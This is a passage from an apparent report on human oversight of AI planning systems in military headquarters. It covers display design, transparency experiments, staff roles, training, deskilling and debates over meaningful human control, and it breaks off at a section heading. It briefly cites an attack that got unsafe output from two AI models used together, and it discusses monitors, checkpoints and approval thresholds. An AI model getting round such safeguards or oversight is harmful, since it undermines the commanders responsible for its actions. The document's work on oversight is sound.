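In the fighter case, the entry for the second runway at base C listed it only as open. A more useful entry would read "Open. Source: base record. Last observed 22 hours ago." The TADMUS display showed how old each alert was instead of the time it occurred, because officers wanted the age and would otherwise have had to work it out.

A screen can link each statement in a language model's text to the passage behind it, as the British tools did. These links help a reviewer find statements with no basis in the documents, but they do not show whether the passage is true or whether the model left out another document that contradicts it.

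Uncertainty is often easier to understand when it is shown as an area or a range. If the staff lost track of an enemy tank battalion at 02:00 and it can move at up to 10 kilometres an hour, by 05:00 it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. A symbol in a single wood hides this, while a shaded circle makes it obvious that someone needs to look for the battalion. An estimate of "35 minutes of fuel on landing" appears to meet a 30-minute minimum, but "28 to 42 minutes" shows that the aircraft might land with less.

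A display that lists assumptions is most useful if it also shows how to check them. In the TADMUS display, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming that it was carrying a weapon. An officer who saw this could send a friendly aircraft to look. A planning system could likewise show "Assumes the bridge bears 40 tonnes. Not checked since Tuesday. An engineer patrol could check it in 20 minutes." The list will still leave out any assumption that neither the developers nor the software identified.

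### Plays

A play is a prepared behaviour that an operator calls up by name, as a sports team does with a rehearsed move. The operator fills in a few details and the software works out the rest. The commander's order "survey this building" in the robot swarm exercise worked this way.

In the fighter case, the duty officer had to divert four aircraft and stop the system from assigning them runways. A play called "Divert" could do both. He would select the aircraft and base D, and the screen would show a preview: "Four aircraft to D. Fuel on landing: 35 minutes. Automatic runway assignment: off." One press would then send all the orders. This would save time and prevent him from forgetting to turn off runway assignment.

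The preview has to show what the play will do in the system's current mode, because a short command can have more effects than the person expects, as in the second Patriot shootdown. Staff also need a way to give ordinary orders, since no set of plays covers every situation.

### Asking why a plan leaves something out

A reviewer who would have chosen a different plan will want to know why the system didn't choose it. Software can often find the exact reason by identifying a minimal conflict, which is a set of goals that can't all be met but becomes achievable if any one of them is dropped.

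For example, a staff wants one engineer company to clear a minefield and repair a bridge before dawn, and a supply unit to deliver fuel. The engineers have time for only one of their two jobs. The minimal conflict is between clearing the minefield and repairing the bridge, and the fuel delivery isn't part of it. If the reviewer asks why the plan doesn't repair the bridge, the answer is that the engineers are clearing the minefield. If the reviewer asks how to get the bridge repaired, the answer is to give up clearing the minefield. The reviewer may then notice an option the software didn't have, such as borrowing engineers from another brigade.

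Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues built a chat interface for such questions (*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, 2026). A planning program works out the conflicts, while language models translate the user's question into a formal query and the result back into ordinary language. The answer therefore doesn't depend on a language model's ability to plan, but the translation can still go wrong.

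### Editing a plan's structure

The interface can also show the plan as a diagram that the reviewer can edit. Each box is a task, and each arrow runs from one task to another that depends on it. In a river crossing, "lay smoke" might point to "first company crosses", which points to "second company crosses". If the arrow from "lay smoke" is missing, the reviewer can draw it instead of explaining the problem in a message that the system might misinterpret.

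Changing one part of a plan can break its connection to the rest. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, tested how well a language model repaired broken plans for teams of AI agents. On arithmetic tasks, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the model redrafted the whole plan, and about 55% when it redrafted only a selected part without seeing the rest. However, redrafting the whole plan sometimes changed parts that were already correct. After either kind of edit, a military planning screen should highlight every change and recheck that no unit has to be in two places at once.

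### Experiments on transparency

Agent transparency means showing operators more of an agent's plans and reasoning. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a three-level model of it, Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). At level 1 the agent shows its goals and current plan, at level 2 its reasoning and constraints, and at level 3 its predictions and their uncertainty. An agent that reroutes a convoy might show the new route at level 1, the report of a mine that prompted the change at level 2, and an estimated arrival between 10:40 and 11:10 at level 3.

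*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with participants acting as the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended two plans, one as its first choice. That choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as it showed more of the model's levels, and their workload did not rise.

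*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) reviews three research programmes. In one simulation, participants watched for threats while monitoring a robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its behaviour better when the display showed all three levels of transparency information than when it showed only the first two, and their workload did not differ. The effects were modest, with the type of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in understanding. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. The review also cites a 2014 experiment in which information on sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved target classification but slowed decisions and increased workload.

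These experiments used simulated missions in which the software controlled a few vehicles. Two studies from 2026 come closer to the task of supervising a modern planner, but neither used soldiers. Fouilhé and colleagues recruited 131 members of the public online and asked them to plan a parent's afternoon, with 19 possible activities of different values and too little time for all of them. Of the participants, 66 received explanations through a chat interface, while the other 65 chose from fixed questions and received standard answers.

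Participants found the chat interface significantly more helpful, but it did not lead to significantly better plans. Chat users scored an average of 20.8 out of 27 points, compared with 20.5 for the other group. Those who asked more questions tended to score higher, although they may have been more motivated to begin with. The software interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. The task contained 224 minimal conflicts, more than anyone would read, so the language model had to choose which to mention. The study did not measure how well it chose.

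In Zeyu He's study, 13 volunteers from an industrial research laboratory each repaired eight faulty plans, four with basic editing tools and four with extra tools that could redraft a selected part or merge and split tasks. They produced slightly better plans with the basic tools. Merging and splitting tasks automatically took less mental effort than doing it by hand, so a tool can make work easier without improving the result.

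Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, and participants checked less carefully as they got tired. By the end, some accepted plausible results without checking, even though most had said beforehand that they usually verified language model output. A military watch can last much longer, so interface tests should include the last hour of a watch as well as the first.

### Do explanations help?

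Supporters of explanations argue that a reviewer needs to know why the system chose a plan to judge it properly. Critics reply that a convincing explanation can make a wrong plan more persuasive. Both effects are plausible. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that automation bias makes people more likely to repeat a system's mistakes, and an explanation that gives only reasons for the recommendation may strengthen this bias.

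In one experiment, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. A route-planning agent suggested changes of route, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to accept bad suggestions when the agent gave a reason for each change than when it gave none. When it gave still more detail, they accepted more bad suggestions again.

Several conditions may explain the difference. An explanation is more likely to help if it reveals what the system did not consider. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent sometimes missed outside information, and participants who could see its reasoning had a better chance of noticing. It also helps if people have the means and time to check the explanation against another source. In the fighter case, "Base C gives the shortest flights within all limits" is true and persuasive, but it gives the reviewer nothing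 to investigate. "Base C has two open runways, and the second was last observed 22 hours ago" gives him a reason to phone the base. Length matters too, because a busy operator may take a long explanation as a sign that the system has been thorough.

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to test it on both good and bad plans. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones without explanations. If explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%, they mainly make reviewers more willing to agree. If the figures become 90% and 20%, the explanations help reviewers tell good plans from bad. Reviewers might report more trust in the system in either case.

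Such tests on serving staff are especially necessary for agentic systems. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices but did not assess how well people could supervise these systems, because this requires experiments with human participants. A suitable experiment would give planning officers a realistic time limit to review plans from a current system, including some with known faults. It would vary the explanations the officers receive and last long enough for them to get tired.

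### What each role needs on screen

People in the five roles need different parts of the same information. The weights in a plan's score matter to the configurer but would distract someone who has ten minutes to divert four aircraft. The monitor and the person taking over should share a view of the problem, so the monitor can point to the problem instead of describing it. If one officer holds several roles, the screen can switch between the layouts below.

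| Role | Information on screen | Controls | How to test the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurer | Settings in familiar units, such as minutes of delay per point of risk, and the plans that each change would alter | Change a setting, rerun old problems, set permissions and expiry dates | Can the configurer predict how a change will affect the plans? |
| Data supplier | Each entry's source, age and reliability, and the plans that depend on it | Correct or suspend an entry, mark it "unknown", alert the people using it | How many planted outdated entries does the supplier find, and how quickly? |
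| Reviewer | The commander's intent next to a few different plans, with their assumptions and anything the system did not assess | Accept, edit or reject a plan, ask why it leaves something out, open low-ranked options | What shares of good plans accepted and bad plans rejected does the reviewer achieve? |
| Monitor | Actual progress against the plan, the age of reports, the reasons for recent changes, and a view independent of the system | Trace a change to its data, contact a unit, alert the person with authority | How soon does the monitor notice a fault, and can they say what will happen next? |
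| Person taking over | The system's mode, orders about to go out, units that depend on each other, and the time left in the intervention window | Pause, divert or start a fallback plan, with a preview of the effects | How many takeovers succeed within the window, without causing new problems? |

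## Dividing the roles among a staff and training people for them

A screen designed for a reviewer helps only if somebody has the job of reviewing. Few headquarters have a post called "reviewer" or "data supplier", so a commander has to divide the five roles among people who already have other work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight in civilian and other work, that oversight doesn't arise by itself, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it.

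### From roles to posts

A large headquarters might divide the work like this:

| Post | Part in the five roles | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Sets the aims and limits that the configurer enters, and approves major plans | Rarely sees the settings |
| Operations officer | Configures the system, reviews plans, and on watch monitors or takes over | May end up checking his own settings |
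| Intelligence officer | Supplies data on the enemy and reviews target lists | May not know which plans use an entry |
| Legal adviser | Helps to write constraints and reviews plans that need a legal judgement | Sees only the plans that somebody sends |
| Data specialist | Connects, cleans and dates the data | May not know what an entry means to the forces |
| Software engineer | Changes the software and often its settings | Has no authority over forces |
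| Contractor | May do the data specialist's or the engineer's job | Also answers to a company |

Legal advisers already do much of what their role requires. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that the US Defense Department has more than 10,000 military and civilian lawyers, whose duties include advising on plans and helping commanders during operations. But while lawyers can read a written order unaided, a threshold of 0.8 means little to them until someone shows them which plans it lets through.

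Contractors are harder to assign a role. US procurement rules don't let them command military forces, but a contractor who changes a threshold can alter what forces do without giving an order. In June 2026 the US Army commissioned three more technology executives into Detachment 201, a unit meant to connect the Army with commercial technology companies (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). Its first members included the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven. Commissioning technologists solves only part of the problem, because it gives them a place in the chain of command but they still have an interest in how their companies' products perform.

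### Engineers on the operations floor

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in August 2020, and the test didn't go especially well. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that 20 people could then do targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

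The corps had operators and engineers work together. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes company engineers who worked beside soldiers in exercises and on deployments, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, timed so that regular exercises would test the latest version. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they told the developers, who quickly improved it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. A separate company, MORSE, ran continuous tests so that the developers weren't the only judges of their own work.

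Probasco relied on interviews with people involved and on watching one exercise. These are good evidence of what participants found useful, but nobody compared the corps with one that kept its engineers elsewhere. The comparison of 20 with 2,000 also seems to be between exercises and a war, and it may leave out the engineers at the 21 or more companies that contributed.

A small team also has little attention to spare. Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If a cell of 20 did this around the clock in 12-hour shifts, the ten people on duty would each have 36 seconds per decision, and nobody would be free to check the data or watch the system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may see how fast the software moves information and underestimate the people and time still needed for judgement. A force with too few people would also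 be less able to cope if the software failed.

US Transportation Command, which transports troops and cargo around the world, moved data scientists and engineers from another building onto the floor of its operations centre when the Iran war began in February 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that operators brought problems to these staff, who had to deliver a first version of a tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 tools in the first two weeks. One searched State Department cables for anything that might affect the command's bases or flight routes. Another summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken hours for a team of perhaps four or five people.

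When more than two new tools appear each day, people other than the builder have little time to test each one. A summary that omits a late flight looks like a complete one, so it would help if the old team still wrote its own summary on some days for comparison. Some of the prototypes are still in use, and each needs an owner who will notice when a data source changes, because the person who built it in a day may have moved to other work.

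### When one person configures and reviews

In the fictional case of the twelve fighters, the settings left out the patrol over the strait, and a reviewer noticed. If the officer who chose the settings had also reviewed the plan, he would probably have forgotten the patrol again for the same reason.

Having a second person review plans is more useful than having the officer who chose the settings check them again. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten plans in 100 omit something the commander wants because the settings omit it. An independent reviewer might catch seven of the ten, while the officer might catch only two.

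A small headquarters may have only one operations officer on watch. It can ask the next higher headquarters to review its plans, or have the intelligence officer compare each plan with the commander's intent, which doesn't require knowing the settings. If it can't have a second person review every plan, it should still require one to review strikes and changes to hard constraints or permissions.

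Adding people can also make responsibility less clear. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that neither would take responsibility. The same could happen with a reviewer and an approver in a headquarters, so the commander has to specify what each of them checks.

Roles are harder to separate when users build their own tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list letting users design their own displays and workflows among the basic functions of these systems. A soldier who does so may be developer, configurer and tester at once. DefenseScoop reported that the Army withdrew a soldier-made tool called VECTOR for a "compliance review". VECTOR was supposed to use past promotion data to help troops prepare for evaluation boards, but officials said it didn't have access to the sensitive data it was said to use. A tool like that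 can embarrass the Army without endangering anyone, but a soldier-made tool that ranks convoys could do more harm. A named person other than its builder should test it before anyone relies on it.

### When an engineer changes a setting during an operation

Suppose a classifier flags possible missile launchers at a low confidence threshold. At two in the morning, analysts complain to an engineer about false alarms, and the engineer raises the threshold. The number of flagged vehicles falls from 67 to 19, and the analysts are pleased. Of the 48 vehicles no longer flagged, 44 are trucks and four are launchers.

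The engineer unknowingly made a military decision about whether fewer false alarms are worth four missed launchers. The monitor sees the number of detections drop by more than two-thirds at 02:00 and could wrongly conclude that the enemy has withdrawn.

A better procedure would take a few minutes longer. The engineer tests the new threshold on saved data and tells the operations officer which results improve and which get worse. The officer decides whether to adopt it. If so, the engineer makes the change and keeps the old setting ready to restore, and somebody tells the monitor. Changes to the colour or layout of a display usually don't need the officer's approval, but hiding an alert does.

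Switching a function off should need less permission than altering it, as it did in the XVIII Airborne Corps. An operator who sees an algorithm mislabel vehicles in fog can't wait for an engineer to find the cause. The exception is a function that units are relying on at the time, such as one that directs smoke during a river crossing.

### Inheriting a running system

An officer who comes on watch takes over a system with settings, overrides and pauses that she didn't choose. Suppose the duty officer in the fighter case had gone off watch before anyone corrected the record for base C. His relief would have seen "Automatic runway assignment: off" with no reason beside it. She might well have switched it back on, and the system would again have sent aircraft to a closed runway.

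A handover therefore has to cover what people changed and why, as well as the state of the operation. The incoming officer needs to know which data the last watch distrusted and which of the system's actions are due soon. She can check her understanding by telling the outgoing officer what she expects the system to do in the next half-hour. If the outgoing officer disagrees, one of them has misunderstood something, and they can resolve it before the outgoing officer leaves.

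A staffing plan has to include time for shift overlaps. Two half-hour overlaps a day add an hour to each 24-hour post, or about 4%. It also helps if the monitor and the duty officer change shifts at different times, so that one of them always remembers the past few hours.

Whole organisations also hand over systems that are in use. Before the Iran war, the US Army's network command transferred network and C2 services from one theatre to another for the first time (Lawrence, 2026, *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters*). Its commander said that this let a theatre in crisis concentrate on the crisis while another ran the services. Making the transfer before the fighting was sensible because it gave both staffs time to find mistakes. The disadvantage is that an officer who suspects a fault at night now has to reach someone in another theatre, who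 may not know what the operation needs.

### The ally who may not see the data

Suppose a coalition planning system sends a Norwegian company along a northern road because an American source has reported mines on the shorter southern one. The Norwegian reviewer isn't cleared to see that report, so she can check the distance, fuel and timing but can't judge whether the detour is necessary.

Maven can restrict data and adapt the screen to each user's role and clearance, which helped NATO members join a 2023 exercise with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Restricting data protects the source, but the plan may then seem to the reviewer to have no reason. The Americans could release a shorter statement, such as "mines probable on the southern road, reported today". If they can't, an officer with access should check that part and sign for it, and the record should show that the Norwegian reviewer approved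 only the rest. At the least, her screen should show that a reason exists but is withheld, unless that would reveal the source.

An allied government may also forbid its troops to take part in certain missions, a restriction called a national caveat. CSET's *Coalition Operations* reports that staffs have tracked caveats in "enormous spreadsheets". A planning system could apply them as hard constraints, and software could prepare a version of each order that every partner is allowed to read. Both uses would save much clerical work. But an error in the release rules could withhold information an ally needs, and the ally would have no way of noticing. Someone with full access should compare a sample of the released versions with the original.

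Technical approval has been quicker than many would expect. NATO's Maven took six months to get initial security accreditation and a year to get full approval, while accreditation can take 18 months on US networks. CSET considers the main obstacles political or bureaucratic. Some allied governments face criticism at home for buying from American companies and want AI systems under their own control. If they get them, coalition staffs will have to connect systems that weren't designed to work together. Horvitz and colleagues point out that developers can't fully test such combinations in advance, so more of the burden falls on the people who monitor them in use.

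### How air traffic control divides the work

Air traffic control divides these roles more clearly than most headquarters do. As Gaube and colleagues describe it, a controller is responsible for one sector of airspace and can accept, change or override the software's advice there. A supervisor monitors several sectors and each controller's workload, and can split a sector when the workload gets too high. Either can disable a faulty system. Engineers diagnose the problems controllers report, and developers retrain the software. Compliance staff, who are separate from operations, can suspend a system. Changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

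The supervisor's job is the most useful part for a headquarters to copy, because none of the five roles includes checking whether a monitor has too much to watch. A senior watch officer could do this, reassigning some of the monitor's units to a colleague before the monitor is overloaded.

Weeks of simulation would be harder to copy in a war. Transportation Command wanted its first versions in a day, and the XVIII Airborne Corps wanted an algorithm that worked in that week's weather. A headquarters could still require weeks of simulation for software that moves forces and use a faster process for software that summarises cables. Air traffic controllers also work with pilots who want to cooperate, while an enemy will try to create situations that the simulation left out. Even in air traffic control, oversight can fail when responsibility is unclear between controller and supervisor, according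 to Gaube and colleagues.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The people in these posts need to understand the military task, the system's behaviour and their own authority. Skill in one of these areas is a poor predictor of skill in the others.

| Knowledge | Example from the fighter case | How people acquire it | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military task | A patrol needs relief by aircraft with the right missiles | Years of planning and exercises | New weapons or enemy tactics |
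| The system's behaviour | The software can change runways by itself and trusts an old record | Practice with the current version and local data | An update, a new data source or a new theatre |
| One's own authority | The duty officer may divert aircraft, and the monitor may not | Orders, briefings and rehearsal | A new commander or a new order |

A technical course provides only part of the second kind. It can teach that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images and that language models invent facts, but not how local settings affect a particular headquarters' system, such as planning software that fills a blank fuel field with last week's figure. A short course might even do harm if it leaves people overconfident, as the nine-country aircraft experiment suggests.

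Updates make even good local training outdated. If the system is updated every 90 days, an officer who spends two years in a post works with about eight versions. Suppose the old version marked missing fuel reports "unknown" and the new one shows the last known figure. An officer who trained on the old version will read that figure as a new report, and will be more confident than a newcomer who has to ask.

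Horvitz and colleagues explain that improving one component can make the whole system worse. For example, a new classifier may be more accurate but give lower scores. If the planning software still discards anything below 0.9, it will miss launchers it used to include. Horvitz and colleagues recommend new tests when a system moves to a new setting or task. Operators also need retraining at those points.

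Fully retraining everyone would take a lot of working time. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the system has more than 100,000 users, at least five times the 20,000 active users announced in 2025. A one-day course for 100,000 people every 90 days would take about 400,000 working days a year. A half-hour session on what had changed, held on the same schedule, would take about 25,000. The short session is enough only if the developers know which changes matter to users, which is another reason to keep engineers near the users.

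### Specialists

To create its own experts, the US Army established an AI and machine-learning specialty for officers, called 49B, on 31 October 2025. Officers could apply from 5 January to 6 February 2026, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. In *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*, the U.S. Army promised to reclassify the first officers by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September 2026. Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025) gave October 2026 as the date for the transfers. These announcements predate the selection, so they don't show how many officers have moved.

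A related specialty, robotics technician, is further along. Its first ten technicians had graduated by early October 2026, according to Slayton (2026) in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*. These technicians should also advise brigades on AI and machine learning, according to the Military Officers Association of America's *Army Stands Up AI, Machine-Learning Career Field for Officers*.

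Specialists can't supervise 100,000 users, so they will do the most good by writing local tests, explaining updates and helping commanders understand settings. Probasco found that the leaders behind Maven combined operational experience with knowledge of both AI and government contracting. The contracting knowledge helped them get a system built. People supervising the system also need operational experience and knowledge of AI, but instead of contracting knowledge they need to know who is authorized to change or stop it. One danger is that other officers will leave every question about the system to the specialists, including whether a plan makes military sense.

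### Which training works

Experimental evidence supports training people with deliberately wrong outputs. In 2008 Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the program's advice more thoroughly, although still not completely. This was a small laboratory experiment, and it tested single diagnoses, which are easier to check than a plan of several pages. An exercise for planning staff should vary the errors, because people who have practised only on fuel errors, for example, may learn to check only the fuel.

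The case for giving reviewers feedback on past recommendations rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Gaube and colleagues recommend feedback on past outcomes to help people interpret warning signs, and name missing feedback as one cause of lost expertise, but they give no measurements. Feedback is also hard to provide in a headquarters. A reviewer who rejects a plan never learns whether it would have worked. The outcome of an approved plan is only weak evidence of whether approving it was right, because a plan with an 80% chance of success still fails one time in five. If a specialist already re-examines a sample of plans to check the reviewers, the results could also serve as feedback, provided the specialist judges each plan only on what the reviewer knew at the time. Re-examining ten plans a week at 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours.

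Regular manual drills have better support, at least for keeping people alert while they monitor automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. This suggests that a headquarters drill should make officers work out a plan themselves. Practising how to switch the software off, or repeating drills by rote as the Patriot crews did, would not exercise the thinking skills that are most likely to fade.

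Other proposals are opinion so far. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends planning exercises in a simulator with compulsory pauses for reflection, to counter automation bias. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) proposes that officers write down their reasoning and colleagues challenge it. Both ideas are inexpensive and plausible, and an army could test them by counting how many planted faults officers catch with and without these measures.

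### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop judgement only by exercising it under uncertainty, so officers who defer to software will never develop it. Applied to planning staffs, the argument is that officers learn to recognise a bad plan partly by making bad plans and watching them fail. If software drafts the plans, junior officers will make fewer of them, and when they become the reviewers in ten or fifteen years, they won't see what is missing. Good results today don't rule this out, because today's senior reviewers learned to plan by hand.

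The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The drop may have another cause, such as a change in the mix of patients. The study also concerns experienced doctors losing a skill, whereas junior staff officers might never acquire theirs. The West Point experiment offers modest support from the military side, because the cadets were more skilled than the public and followed wrong advice less often.

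The opposing view is that AI leaves more time for practice. In the CADET trial, a synchronization matrix took about 16 person-hours to make by hand, and the software's version took about 20 minutes to check. In an eight-hour training day, a team of four could make one plan by hand in the morning and examine a dozen from the software in the afternoon. They would see more kinds of failure than officers who spent the day making two plans by hand. Software can also simulate the enemy and show within minutes how a plan might go wrong.

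This reply is right that AI can free time for training, but a commander under pressure may instead use the saved hours to produce more plans or to run the headquarters with fewer people, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear. The headquarters has to put the training time in the schedule before posts are cut.

It is also unclear how much practice at planning by hand a reviewer needs. A reviewer can notice that a patrol has no relief without calculating fuel for twelve aircraft by hand. An army could find out by having one group of junior officers plan half their exercises by hand while another group always starts from the software's draft. After a year, both groups would review the same plans, some with known faults. Officers who could take part are already entering service, and the comparison will be harder to make once none of them has learned to plan without the software.

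## When filling these roles amounts to human control

Even when a headquarters has trained people in all five roles, it can still be unclear whether people control the system. Officials usually cite human approval as evidence of control, as the Pentagon did when it said that commanders using Agent Network remain in charge of every decision.

### The approval argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

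1. A person approves each consequential action.
2. Whoever can refuse an action controls it.
3. So people control the system.

The first premise depends on which actions count as consequential. Suppose a control system makes 60 small changes overnight, each within its permissions. It moves fuel, a bridging company and some radars north. In the morning it offers the commander three plans of attack, all in the north. She would have preferred the south, but moving the fuel back would take two days. She still approves every attack, but the overnight changes have determined where it takes place. *Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense opinion article by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, argues against relying on final approval because the software may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets by the time it requests it. Requiring a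 person to approve all 60 changes would solve this but lose much of the speed that made the system attractive.

The second premise fails when refusal isn't practicable. A reviewer may have only seconds to decide, or refusing may leave her with no plan when the enemy is an hour away. She may also have no reason to refuse if she sees only an outdated record, like the one behind the Minab strike. Authority to refuse doesn't give her control if she can't examine what she is approving.

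Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because operators can control each action without controlling the combined effect. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker tried to get unsafe output from two AI models. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by using them together. A headquarters is a very different setting, but there too a series of individually acceptable steps can produce a result nobody would have accepted.

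The argument would be better if it treated control as a matter of degree. People control an outcome to the extent that someone can find out what is about to happen, has the time and authority to change it, and has an acceptable alternative. Someone must also have chosen, or at least seen, the limits that shaped the options. Much of the dispute is about when these conditions must hold.

### Meaningful human control and human judgement

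The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of concern that autonomous weapons might operate over wide areas for long periods without a supervisor. It has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from earlier papers by Ekelhof and Eklund:

- Operators have the training and information to make informed decisions about the system.
- They have a means of intervening, and enough time to use it.
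- Designers and testers have made the system predictable and reliable.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

None of these elements requires a person to approve every action, but approval alone does not satisfy them all. For example, a reviewer with only ten seconds to press an "approve" button would not meet the second element.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that 42 states still called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the group in September 2025.

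The United States uses a different standard. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a US government paper from 2018, the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the circumstances and even the function within a weapon. People must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. An officer could therefore exercise judgement by deciding to switch on an automatic defence system, yet have no control over what it then shoots at.

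### Judgement at the point of decision

Those who place control at the moment of decision argue that no one knows all the relevant facts before then. Someone who set the system's limits last week couldn't have known that a bus would stop beside the target. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, add that slow procedures once made people pause and reflect. As systems become more autonomous, human judgement moves into design and policy, and people no longer deliberate at the point of action. Accountability is also clearer when an identifiable person makes the decision.

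The overnight changes are a problem for this view because the commander's careful judgement in the morning came too late. Annett and Giordano acknowledge the problem, writing that software which ranks, frames and narrows information constrains the recipient's judgement. They also warn that commanders may learn the results of an action through the same data systems that recommended it, and so mistake the software's consistency for success.

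They propose adding decision points. The system would have to stop for human approval at defined escalation thresholds, show how it reached its output, and keep a log that others can audit. In the overnight case, the threshold might be any set of changes that would take more than 12 hours to reverse. The system would then have asked the commander about the fuel while she still had a choice. This is a good remedy, but it works only if a configurer has thought of the right threshold beforehand.

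### Control built in earlier

Annett and Giordano's Synthesized Command and Control puts more weight on that earlier work. The Breaking Defense article argues that people should build the commander's intent into the software so that human choices limit every automated decision. It warns that automated decisions will otherwise limit human ones. People then exercise authority mainly by designing and adjusting the conditions under which the system decides.

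The proposal describes a system's behaviour as a spectrum. Low frequencies represent what should change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick responses to local events. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each part, as an equaliser does with bass and treble. If the commander intends to hold a bridge until noon, the system might be free to swap the platoons guarding it but unable to give up the bridge. The weights change with the mission, the conditions and the acceptable risk.

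However, how slowly something changes is a poor guide to whether the system should preserve it. If the configurer has misread the intent, the weighting will preserve the mistake. If the convoy that needed the bridge turns back, one new report should override an objective that has stood for days. The article doesn't explain how to measure the "frequency" of a tactical decision, and it reports no trial, so the spectrum is more an analogy than a working method.

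The weights are meant to adapt, and *Losing the Loop* keeps compulsory human checkpoints. These measures deal with the convoy only if someone with the authority to change the objective notices that it has turned back. Building intent in early therefore leaves fewer decisions for later, but the system still needs a monitor and a person who can take over.

### Command of a trusted subordinate

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "control" with "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. The machine acts on its own within the commander's intent, and the commander remains accountable for the result. They also argue that direct control needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and that it slows autonomous systems down.

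In their fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and he chooses the one with moderate cover. He tells it to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

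The approval had little effect because the vehicle was already on the detour. If the commander was in control, it was because his intent guided the vehicle's choice. Hepworth and colleagues consider acting on intent in this way to be the disciplined initiative that armies want from people.

The comparison with a subordinate has limits. A lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain why, knows he may be punished, and has a relationship of trust with his commander. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines. They also describe a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might think it had bonded with him, but it follows him because of a quirk in its reward function. The story also doesn't show that machines can interpret intent, because its writers decided that the detour would be safe.

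They reply that a commander needs only one-way confidence in a system that has passed tests for a bounded task. That is reasonable for a vehicle that engineers can test on thousands of routes, but harder to justify for a campaign-planning system whose memory changes every day. Devitt's earlier version of the idea, from 2023, avoids part of the problem. She proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. The commander could have said, "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 10%." He would then have decided in advance how far the vehicle could exceed the limit, instead of leaving that decision to the vehicle.

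### The argument from speed

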